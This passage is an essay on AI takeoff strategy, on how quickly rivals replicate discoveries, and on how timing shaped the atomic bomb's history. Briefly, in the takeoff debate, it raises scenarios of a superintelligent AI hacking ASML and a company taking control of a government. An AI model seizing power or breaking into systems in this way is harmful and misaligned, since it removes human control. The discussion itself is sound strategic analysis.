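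Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be enough if it lasted. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be in a strong enough position. He quoted Christiano, who accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. They disagreed mainly about whether anything as small as a company could get that far ahead.

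### A century of change in a decade

Rapid change would also leave governments less time to respond, whoever was in the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the amount of research AI could do, measured by how many people it would take to do the same work, was growing at least 25-fold each year. For a century of progress in a decade, total effort would have to grow about 600-fold, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. If AI research matched human research and then grew only fivefold a year, it would increase about ten million times in a decade. Drug trials and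 physical experiments would still take time, so some fields would advance much faster than others. But this growth is so far above 600-fold that MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place within ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first atomic bomb test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

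MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if every process had sped up equally, the same events would have happened sooner. But people can't think ten times faster, and legislatures and courts often keep to fixed timetables. If technology advanced ten times faster, a government elected for four years would face 40 years' worth of new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a history in which technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

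In such a decade, a small change of date could matter a great deal, even if nobody had a lead. If a window might close at any point in a 20-year span, moving a development forward by one year within that span would have a 5% chance of shifting it from after the closing date to before it. If faster change compressed the span to two years, the chance would be 50%.

AI could also help people decide faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly but doubt that this would be enough, because people would still have to make many of the decisions, and some problems would arise before any AI was reliable enough to advise on them. Governments can already act within days in a war or a banking crisis, but usually by using powers and plans they prepared beforehand. So the scenario is a better argument for preparing early than for thinking institutions could do nothing once the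 decade began.

### Copying and catching up

People most often doubt that a lead will last because copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how much this matters for whole economies. An economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same steady rate. But once machines can do all the work of research and of building more machines, growth might accelerate, with larger economies growing faster. In Davidson's illustrative equation, by the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown by only about 13%, and the larger is about 71 times its size.

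Trade makes a short lead less likely to decide the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. A country with a quarter of the world's output would have to raise its share above half before it could outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the United States might do that with a lead in AI, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

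Davidson is more worried about copying. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technologies invented elsewhere. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, even a published graph of the model's performance made it easier for others to build similar systems. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. Its government would have to prevent its companies from making very profitable sales abroad.

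In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo replied that people copy technology at human speed. If a country with superintelligent AI were innovating at 100 times the normal pace, engineers elsewhere would still need months or years to take apart its products and work out how to make them. By then the products would be obsolete. He also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would do the secret work and few people would know secrets they could sell. On these assumptions, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary military progress. He argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

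This avoids the mistake of 2019, because it assumes the acceleration happens inside the leading country. Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up as much as inventing if AI does both. But he accepted that a follower's AI might be too far behind to help much. He thought that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He remained less certain than Kokotajlo, partly because the leader would still need other companies. For example, ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI could hack ASML or lure away its suppliers. Neither had much evidence, since nobody has seen how quickly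 people copy technology when progress is 100 times faster than normal.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) explores the same disagreement with a model of two competing economies. The leader's AI improves as people use it more, and the profits pay for more hardware, which allows still wider use. The follower copies and invests. In some of the thousands of simulations the follower catches up, but in others the feedback outweighs the copying and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen even if AI doesn't improve itself, because profits and experience can be enough. Sytsma also finds that the follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small than by responding more strongly later.

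The simulations cover a wide range of assumptions because nobody knows which are right, so they can't show how likely dominance is. Sytsma also assumes that advanced AI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can rely on it. The report is more useful for identifying what to measure, such as how fast AI spreads through the leader's economy and how much its developers learn from that use.

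### Turning capability into control

A project could have by far the best AI and still be unable to dominate anyone. As Grace points out, copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity while working for thousands of customers with different aims. This is what usually happens when a company sells a technology, and it would give no single actor control of the world.

Military power takes more than intelligence. An AI might design a new weapon, but somebody would have to test it, build it in quantity and fit it into existing forces. Any country with nuclear weapons could threaten to retaliate unless the leader could find and destroy nearly all of them, including those on submarines. Rivals who believed a short lead would leave them hopelessly behind might also attack first, which could end the lead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that the data centres where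 companies develop AI are quite vulnerable to cyberattacks and bombs.

Even a large military advantage doesn't guarantee lasting control. The United States had far more advanced weapons than the Taliban and drove them from power in Afghanistan within a few months in 2001, but they retook Kabul in 2021. The United States was also the only nuclear power for four years and did not gain control of the world. A defender of the view can reply that the United States chose not to use its full strength in either case, and that Bostrom's definition concerns whether an actor could dominate the world, not whether it would. That is fair, but anyone predicting the effect of a lead still has to consider how the leader would be willing to use it.

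But the leader may not need to defeat everyone by force. Cortés relied heavily on local allies, and in Kokotajlo's scenarios a company gains control of the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it. An advantage in persuasion or planning might then be worth more than the company's size suggests. Such an advantage is much harder to measure than a lead in missiles, so the doubling formula is little help in judging how large it would have to be.

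### Date, lead and first place

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questioned whether the idea of a race fits most technologies. Electricity made Edison rich, but it didn't change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has it. He thought much the same was true of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had slightly worse planes. Alexander expected AI to be more like the stealth bomber, so that being two years behind would only mean having a somewhat worse AI. He made an exception for a very fast takeoff, but he didn't think anyone could control the AI in that case.

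Alexander's examples show that the inventor of a technology seldom gains power over other countries. They are less convincing about gaps in general. A country two years behind is half as capable if capability doubles every two years, but one sixty-fourth as capable if it doubles every four months, so a technology can produce huge differences without being all-or-nothing. Britain's early lead in industry changed the balance of power for several generations, although that lead rested on many inventions and lasted for decades. In a later essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander agrees that the more important AI turns out to be, the more it matters who gets it first, but argues that safety measures would affect the race too little to matter.

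People who talk about races often treat three claims as one: that an early date matters, that a lead matters, and that it matters who is first. The table shows how the date, the lead, and who is first can each change while the other two stay the same. In this invented example, company A finishes a system after 60 months and company B after 72.

| Change | A finishes | B finishes | What is different |
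|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 60 | Month 72 | Nothing |
| Both work faster | Month 48 | Month 60 | The date |
| Only B works faster | Month 60 | Month 66 | The length of the lead |
| A and B swap places | Month 72 | Month 60 | Who is first |

The "century in a decade" argument concerns dates and pace, and it would apply even if both companies finished on the same day. Bostrom's argument concerns the length of the lead. It is a reason to prefer company A to company B only if they would use the same advantage differently. A very small lead matters mainly when some rule gives everything to the winner, as a broad patent can.

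One decision can change both when a technology arrives and how large the leader's advantage is. If A works faster and finishes in month 54, its lead grows to 18 months as long as B keeps to its original schedule. But Bostrom notes that rivals often try harder once somebody has shown that a thing is possible, or once they fear falling behind. If A's early results spur B to finish in month 60, both systems arrive sooner and A's lead shrinks to 6 months, half its original length.

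## How soon someone else would have done it

A choice changed only a date if somebody else would have produced much the same thing later, so the four views disagree first about how soon that would have happened. Barnett and colleagues expect replacements to come quickly, whereas Mokyr thinks surgeons could have had anaesthesia a century earlier. The argument about short leads also depends on an estimate of this time, because a leader's advantage lasts only until somebody catches up.

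Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how often discoveries are duplicated. Ogburn and Thomas had about 150 cases in 1922, and Merton later wrote of "thousands of instances". Calculating a rate also requires the total number of discoveries that somebody might have duplicated, and the lists leave out those that only one person made. A few thousand duplicates would be a large share of ten thousand discoveries but a tiny share of ten million. The compilers also drew mostly on famous discoveries, which attract more rivals and more historians.

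The number of independent discoveries depends on how independence is defined. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) traces how researchers in fields from neuroscience to traffic engineering arrived at similar mathematics for systems close to a sudden change. It counts between six and twelve independent discoveries, depending on how much contact with earlier work the definition allows.

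### Counting the duplicates

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists about being "anticipated", or scooped, as scientists now call it. More than 60% said it had happened to them at least once in their careers, and about a third were worried about their current work, according to *Competition in Science* (1974). To estimate the risk for a single project, Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* uses the 1.2% of respondents who said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. This roughly fits the career figure, since a scientist who completed 40 projects at that rate would have a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. But Hagstrom relied on scientists to judge whether a rival's result was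 really the same as theirs.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies a field whose records show directly how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and each problem has one right answer. Journals require them to deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps each result secret until publication, usually two to six months later. If a second team deposits the same protein, or a very similar one, before the first team's result becomes public, the second team can't have copied the first.

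Between 1999 and 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races. They involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. The chance of losing one was about 3%, although the biologists they surveyed put it at 27%. (Clancy uses a figure of 2.9% of proteins, from an earlier version of the study.)

In one race to determine the structure of a protein complex, a team in Leiden collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team deposited its structure in a data bank on 27 March 2013, and the Leiden team deposited its own a week later. When the Leiden team saw the Irvine structure, they found the position of its parts "essentially identical" to that in their own. Judging by the data bank's release dates, the structure would have become available about two months later without the Irvine team.

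The study leaves out rivals who were further behind. Teams that were scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit one than teams scooped at the last stage. They often added other structures or wrote more about what the protein does. So a rival's success can change what the losing team produces, and the finished work is then a poor guide to what the team would have published if it had won.

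Duplicates are harder to recognise in fields without a single right answer. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that were new to that field and stayed in use. Clancy reports that 3,488 words first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and reappeared in at least one later year. For 197 of these words (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, but some of those papers shared an author.

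Painter and colleagues looked more closely at five words that reappeared every year, including "epigenome" and "exome". Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 shared no authors with the others and did not cite them, and 13 of those shared no references with them either. But the words came from outside the field, and several people can easily borrow the same idea when it is already spreading through a neighbouring science. The result is therefore better evidence of how quickly ideas spread than of how often people invent the same thing.

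American patents give a far lower rate of duplicate invention. The patent office decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period. Even if every case was a true duplicate, that is only about 0.02%. But interferences miss many duplicates. The telephone would not count, because Gray never filed the application that would have started an interference.

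Clancy also looked at how often people later reinvented patented inventions. Within a decade, examiners had cited about 14% of a large sample of patents when rejecting other people's applications for lack of novelty. Many of those applicants narrowed their claims and got a patent anyway, so he estimates that people reinvented at most 8% of the inventions, or about 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this figure because some applicants may have been adapting an invention they had read about, while other people who would have reinvented something found the patent first and gave up.

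### From a yearly chance to a waiting time

These studies measure how often two people make the same discovery at about the same time. Replacement time concerns what happens if the first person never makes it. Suppose that in each year there is a chance p that somebody else will. If that chance stays the same,

chance that nobody has made the discovery after n years = (1 − p)ⁿ

The median wait is the time at which this chance falls to one half:

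median wait = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Chance of discovery each year | Median wait | Chance nobody has made it after 4 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 99.6% | 98% |
| 2% | 34 years | 92% | 67% |
| 3% | 23 years | 89% | 54% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 66% | 12% |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 24% | Under 0.1% |

If one person drops a discovery and the chance that someone else makes it is 2% or 3% a year, it will probably still be missing 20 years later. At 10% a year, somebody will probably have made it by then, but there is a 66% chance that nobody will have made it after four years. The discovery will then usually come too late to affect anything people settled in those four years, even though it is almost certain in the long run.

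The result depends heavily on how long a period the measured chance covers. Clancy starts by treating 2% to 3% as a yearly figure. He points out that if 3% is instead the chance of being scooped over a two-year project, there is a 74% chance that nobody has made the discovery after 20 years. The protein data suggest a shorter period, because Hill and Stein measured the chance of losing to a rival between submission and publication, which takes only a few months. A 3% chance every four months is nearly 9% a year, which leaves only a 16% chance that nobody has solved the protein after 20 years. The median wait is about 8 years if the 3% covers four months, 23 years if it covers one year, and 45 years if it covers two.

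The assumption that the chance stays constant is also doubtful. In mathematics, a problem can go unsolved for decades before two people solve it almost at once. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty 2018) gives several examples. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem, and in 1896 two mathematicians completed separate proofs. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations. Camille Jordan had published most of it in a book in 1870, but hardly anybody needed it until mathematicians were close to classifying all the finite simple groups. For a century the yearly chance of rediscovery seems to have been close to zero, and then it rose sharply.

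The chance that someone else will solve a problem can also fall if the field moves on to other questions or the problem comes to require methods that few people understand. In 1998, a doctoral student proved a well-known 1977 conjecture in graph theory using difficult techniques that a small, well-coordinated group had developed. Whitty thinks it very unlikely that anybody else would have proved it at the same time.

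Even if the chance of making each discovery never changed, the average chance among those not yet made would fall, because people would make the likely discoveries first. Suppose that nine discoveries in ten have a 1% chance of being made each year and the tenth has a 20% chance. The average starts at 2.9%, the same as the figure for proteins. After 20 years, 74% of the discoveries would still be missing, compared with 56% if every discovery had a 2.9% chance. The median wait is about three years for a discovery in the likelier group and 69 years for the rest. An average rate is therefore very little help in estimating how quickly somebody would have replaced Bell, or any other inventor, unless one knows which group the discovery belongs to.

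### Discoveries that many people are looking for

Important discoveries are probably more likely than others to be ones that someone else would soon have made. Papers on the proteins in Hill and Stein's races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other proteins. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because a crowded field also has more people to cite each paper.

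In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein avoided this problem by estimating each protein's potential from information available before anyone began work on it, such as how much scientists had already written about it and whether it occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with more potential. The busiest group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the median group. Competition led teams to rush the most promising projects and produce lower-quality structures, so a quick replacement may also be a worse one.

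The other evidence is less direct but consistent with this. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work was cited more were more likely to have been scooped, even after accounting for how much they published. Patent examiners also cited valuable patents more often when rejecting later applications, where value was measured by signs such as whether the owner kept paying the renewal fees.

Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are fairly robust to the loss of any one contributor, but the details are not. To illustrate this, he assumes that an important discovery has a 10% chance of being made each year, so the chance that nobody has made it after 20 years is 12%. The 10% is not a measured figure, so the direction of his conclusion is better supported than the size of the difference between main lines and details. Such details can still decide who controls a technology,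 as the broad reading of Bell's patent did.

Clancy makes an exception for discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Few people try to make them, so if the only person working on one gives up, it could be a very long time before anyone else tries. Ether anaesthesia seems to have been one such discovery, and the telephone may have been another, since Gray saw little commercial value in it.

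### Whether breakthroughs come in groups

A recent study reaches a bolder conclusion than Clancy's about the most important scientific work. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, used citations to look for multiple discoveries among breakthroughs. They relied on a measure called the disruption index, which is high when later writers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. For any given paper,

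D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references.

Li and colleagues take a high score to mean that the paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They selected 12,564 papers published between 1900 and 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that shared a most-cited reference as multiple discoveries.

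Merton had expected the number of times people make each discovery to follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by independent events that happen at the same average rate. Under that distribution, discoveries made many times would be extremely rare. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, in which a few references had each been displaced by an unusually large number of breakthroughs. The same pattern appeared in Merton's own 264 cases, in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, and in a list of 1,434 multiples compiled over ten years. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

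The long tail is plausible and fits the evidence that some problems attract far more people than others, but it doesn't show that breakthroughs in general are inevitable. The sample contains only breakthroughs that somebody made, so it can't show how many breakthroughs people missed. A long-tailed distribution can also consist mostly of very small groups, including breakthroughs that stand alone.

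The conclusion also assumes that papers with the same most-cited reference are interchangeable. To support this, Li and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields and found that 62% of disruptive papers shared a field with their most-cited reference, compared with 1.5% for papers paired at random. But scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so a fairer comparison would be with ordinary papers and their most-cited references. Even papers in the same field may be unrelated, since some fields are as broad as molecular biology. Two papers can also displace the same older one by answering different questions it raised.

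Sharing a reference is no better as evidence that two papers were independent. The method doesn't require the papers to have appeared at about the same time, so whoever wrote the later one could have read the earlier one. One of the study's main examples is the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick published their double helix in 1953, in the same issue of *Nature* as a paper by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, and both papers rejected an earlier model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. But Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Crick finished their model. Franklin might well have worked out the structure without them, but the two papers are not independent evidence that anyone else would have found it.

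Alonzo Church and Alan Turing are a better example. In 1936 and 1937 they published separate proofs that no general procedure can decide whether any given mathematical statement is provable. Church used a system of notation called lambda calculus, and Turing imagined a simple machine. Li and colleagues say that science would still have advanced if Church's approach had become the dominant one. That is probably true, but it would have advanced with different ideas, which is a difference in form. They also accept that funding and collaboration "shape how and when" breakthroughs happen, so historical choices could affect both form and timing.

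The index has a further weakness that matters especially for multiple discoveries. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that it can collapse when the discoverers cite each other. Suppose that two teams make the same discovery, the second cites the first, and 100 later papers cite both teams and nothing else on the subject. The first team's paper scores about 1. The second team's paper scores −1, because everyone who cites it also cites one of its references. A search for high scores would keep one paper and throw away its twin. (Researchers also disagree about whether the index depends on the length of a paper's reference list. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, argue that it does not.)

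Kim and colleagues developed another method, which looks for papers that have had a similar influence on later work. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied it to 36,113 papers submitted to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2025. Of 483,809 possible pairs, 162 passed basic checks, and only four of those were on the same topic. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are much rarer in AI than in physics, possibly because AI researchers post their papers online so quickly. A second team working on the same idea can read the first team's paper within weeks, cite it and present its own work as a follow-up. Duplicates could therefore be rare even if another team would have made the same discovery very soon afterwards. The check for true duplicates would have missed these cases because it excluded pairs in which one paper cited the other.

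### Communities cut off from each other

Wars provide a different kind of evidence, because they can stop scientists from reading one another's work for years. If both sides still make the same discoveries, someone would probably have made them anyway. If they pursue different lines of research, isolation has changed the direction of research as well as its timing.

Clancy describes a study of the First World War by the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. To see whether research subjects had also changed, the economists translated paper titles into English and measured how similar each was to the five closest titles from each side.

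Before the war, an American paper's title was about as similar to German titles as to other American ones. The gap between American and German titles then widened every year until the fighting ended. It stopped growing once journals circulated again, but it did not close completely. The two sides had increasingly studied different subjects, which suggests that isolation did more than delay the same work, since a delay alone should have left them studying much the same subjects.

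Part of this divergence may have had nothing to do with isolation, since governments at war wanted different research and many scientists were in uniform. Similar titles also show only that people worked on related subjects, not that they made the same discoveries. If the other side had a 3% chance each year of making a missing discovery, four years of war was too short to learn much about whether it would eventually have done so.

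The Cold War kept mathematicians apart for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose study Clancy also describes, found large differences between Soviet and American mathematics. From the 1930s, Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that trained exceptional students, including Vladimir Arnold. Arnold solved a famous problem in the 1950s and helped found a new branch of geometry. American mathematicians did much less work in these areas than their numbers would suggest.

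After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans began citing Soviet papers much more often. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet scientists had already worked extensively on problems of that kind.

But important results also appeared on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Stephen Cook in Toronto, who published in 1971, and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently found roughly equivalent versions of a result that became central to computer science. Ray Solomonoff, doing research for the US military in the early 1960s, also thought of Kolmogorov's way of measuring how complex a piece of information is. Whitty gives these examples and an older one, the Bernoulli numbers. This sequence of fractions first appeared explicitly in books by Takakazu Seki, published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob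 Bernoulli, published in Switzerland in 1713. The sequence is too specific to count as a general trend in mathematics, so separate communities sometimes converge on details too.

These examples are another list without a total, so they can't show how often the two sides matched. Some of the most important ideas also probably crossed the Iron Curtain. If most Soviet discoveries had been both important and unknown in America, we might expect American mathematics to have improved dramatically once they became available. Clancy notes that the total number of papers and their citations did not change much, which could mean that Americans already had the most important results.

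Recent work on group behaviour suggests that separate large communities might agree with each other more than small ones do. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites an experiment by Douglas Guilbeault, Andrea Baronchelli and Damon Centola, in which separate groups invented categories for things they had never seen before. Large groups independently arrived at very similar categories. American and Soviet mathematics were both large communities, which might help explain their matching results. But every group in the experiment classified the same things, whereas the two countries' mathematicians often chose different problems, partly because of who had taught them.

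When the isolation ended, Americans learned what Soviet mathematicians had done by reading their papers and meeting them, just as people in Mesoamerica got carts from the Spanish. That doesn't show that the missing discoveries were inevitable. As a more direct test, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that had not reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart.

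## What a year or two changed in the history of nuclear weapons

During the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on an atomic bomb. Historians know roughly when each programme began, what delayed it and what it learned from the others, so they can estimate how much particular decisions sped up or slowed down the work. They can also examine what people decided in the time gained or lost, and whether the change in timing would still have mattered by 1960. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all developed atomic bombs by that year, and all but France had hydrogen bombs.

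### The American start

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make an extremely powerful bomb. Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under the physicist Lyman Briggs, but it made very slow progress. The government spent about $15 million on the work in the three years to September 1942, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

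Scientists in Britain got ahead on the theory. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. A French physicist had published an estimate of at least 13 tons the year before. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to the MAUD committee, whose report of July 1941 made a bomb look much easier to build than the Americans had thought.

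Briggs filed his copy without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the results. By the end of 1941, Lawrence, Vannevar Bush (who ran the government's wartime research) and others had taken over the work from the committee. It grew into the Manhattan Project, which tested the first bomb in July 1945.

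In *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) argues that when the United States got the atomic bomb depended mainly on when serious work began. He thinks the Americans might have had a bomb by July 1944 if they had decided in 1940 instead of 1941 that it was worth pursuing. He sees no reason they could not have decided earlier, since British scientists already had.

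In *Bez roznětu*, a Czech study of alternative histories of the bomb, Ulvr (2024) considers it unlikely that starting the project in 1940 would have gained even a few months. Such a project would have lacked the British findings and scientists that the Manhattan Project used. He also argues that the Americans were not idle, since the Uranium Committee was receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars by the summer of 1940.

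Ulvr is right that some necessary knowledge was missing. Nobody isolated plutonium, the material in two of the first three bombs, until early 1941. But a few hundred thousand dollars was a tiny sum for a project that eventually cost nearly two billion. By Ord's count, Briggs held back the British report for five months, so several months seems quite possible, though a whole year looks optimistic.

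A technical choice may also have delayed the bomb. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford repeats the physicist Edward Teller's complaint about a 1942 decision by General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. To separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, Groves chose to force a uranium gas through membranes and dropped a centrifuge method. Benford thinks centrifuges would have produced a bomb by the spring of 1944. Ord gives this some support, since small teams made centrifuges work after the war with fairly minor changes, and they proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. But American, British and Soviet engineers had run into trouble with centrifuges during the war, so Benford has little basis for his certainty that another six months would have been enough.

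Better information would not always have led to an earlier bomb. The MAUD report put the cost of a plant making ten uranium bombs a year at $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that. An accurate estimate might have scared politicians off. Ord suggests that the Americans might also have abandoned plutonium if they had known at the outset how difficult it would be to detonate.

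### The end of the war as a deadline

Nobody in the Manhattan Project could choose when the war would end, and the bomb arrived very close to several dates that mattered.

| Event | Date | Distance from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin meet at Yalta to discuss the post-war settlement | 4 February 1945 | 6 months before |
| Germany surrenders | 8 May 1945 | 3 months before |
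| Soviet attack on Japan, on the date Stalin had given | About 15 August 1945 | 9 days after |
| Planned American invasion of Japan | Early November 1945 | 3 months after |

If the bomb had been ready three months earlier, the United States could have used it against Germany, though it is less clear whether it would have. In May 1943 the project's leaders favoured a Japanese fleet in the Pacific as the first target, because a bomb that failed would sink in deep water and because they thought the Germans would learn more from a dud. But in December 1944, during a German offensive, Roosevelt asked Groves whether he could bomb Germany too. Groves later said the president had been "perfectly prepared" to order it, according to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*.

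Groves told Roosevelt that using an atomic bomb on Germany would be difficult, because the United States had no B-29 bombers in Europe and the Germans would try hard to shoot down any new aircraft. Wellerstein suspects that Groves tidied up this explanation afterwards and mainly wanted to avoid another commitment. Ulvr notes that a B-29 had landed in Britain as early as March 1944, so there was no fundamental obstacle. The Allies had already burned several German cities with ordinary bombs, so it is hard to believe they would have ruled out an atomic one if the outcome of the war had still been uncertain.

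An atomic bomb would have had little military effect on Germany in April 1945, when the country was about to collapse, but it could have mattered much more in July 1944. If Germany had surrendered that summer, Soviet troops would have been much further east, and the line that divided Europe for the next 45 years might have run somewhere else. Wellerstein also wonders whether Roosevelt, with a working bomb, would have conceded as much to Stalin at Yalta or pressed him to join the war against Japan.

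If the bomb had been ready later, it might never have been dropped on a city. Wellerstein (2015), in *Were there alternatives to the atomic bombings?*, points out that American leaders had more options in August 1945 than bombing or invading. They could have waited for the Soviet attack, bombed a purely military target, or told the Japanese that they could keep their emperor. They could also have set off a bomb as a demonstration and still had several more before the invasion date. According to an essay on the history website Bunk, an official American survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 without either the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack.

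That survey's conclusion was speculation after the event. Even after two atomic bombs and a Soviet invasion, the Japanese government held out for several more days while it sought assurances about the emperor. So a bomb ready only in November might have come after a surrender, or during an invasion that had already killed a great many people.

A shift of a few weeks could also have mattered. Some American leaders hoped that Japan would surrender before the Soviet Union entered the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin brought his attack forward by about a week, to 9 August, and Soviet troops then occupied northern Korea. If the bomb had been ready in June and Japan had surrendered at once, Soviet troops might not have entered Korea, and it might not have become two countries.

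None of these changes would have made much difference to which countries had nuclear weapons in 1960. They could have changed whether Korea was divided and whether Hiroshima survived. Their effect on the habit of not using nuclear weapons, which has lasted since 1945, is harder to judge. Most of the project's scientists feared that bombing Japan would set a precedent. Teller suggested in July 1945 that using the bomb might show people how terrible it was and make a nuclear peace more likely. Ord thinks both effects are probably real but doesn't know which is stronger. If he is right, the world could have been either safer or more dangerous by 1960 without the bombing of Hiroshima.

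### How much individuals mattered

Ord thinks many people had a dramatic effect on the bomb's development, and that some may have moved the date by a year or more. His list includes Oliphant and Briggs, who pushed in opposite directions, and Groves, whose appointment he calls a major turning point. He admits the list is subjective and favours people whose actions left good records. It also favours those who happened to have large effects, so it can't show how much influence a determined person should have expected to have.

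If one scientist had missed an idea, another would often have had it soon after. In 1933 Leo Szilard, the physicist behind Einstein's letter, thought of a chain reaction in which each split atom releases particles that split others. He kept the idea quiet, but the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had it a year later. Few others saw the possibility until January 1939, when scientists announced that they had split uranium. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then all saw it within about a week.

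A programme could go for years without correcting a mistake that had a fairly simple solution. The American programme worked for two years before the British explained that a uranium bomb needed fast neutrons. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, decided that it would not work in a reactor, and never found the error, so they had to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Soviet scientists thought a reactor needed enriched uranium because they had only considered mixing the uranium evenly with the material that slows neutrons. They began to consider other arrangements in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were using natural uranium.

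Szilard may have helped prolong the German mistake about graphite by persuading Fermi not to publish his measurements of it. But Soviet scientists published theirs in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. This is a reason to be careful about crediting Szilard with the delay.

The plutonium bomb shows how individual scientists could affect the number of weapons without much changing the date of the first one. It needed implosion, in which precisely shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Ord thinks implosion would probably not have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. The uranium bomb was much simpler and didn't need them, so the United States could still have bombed Hiroshima in August. But it was producing enough uranium for only one such bomb every two months, so a second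 bomb would not have followed three days later, and probably not before October.

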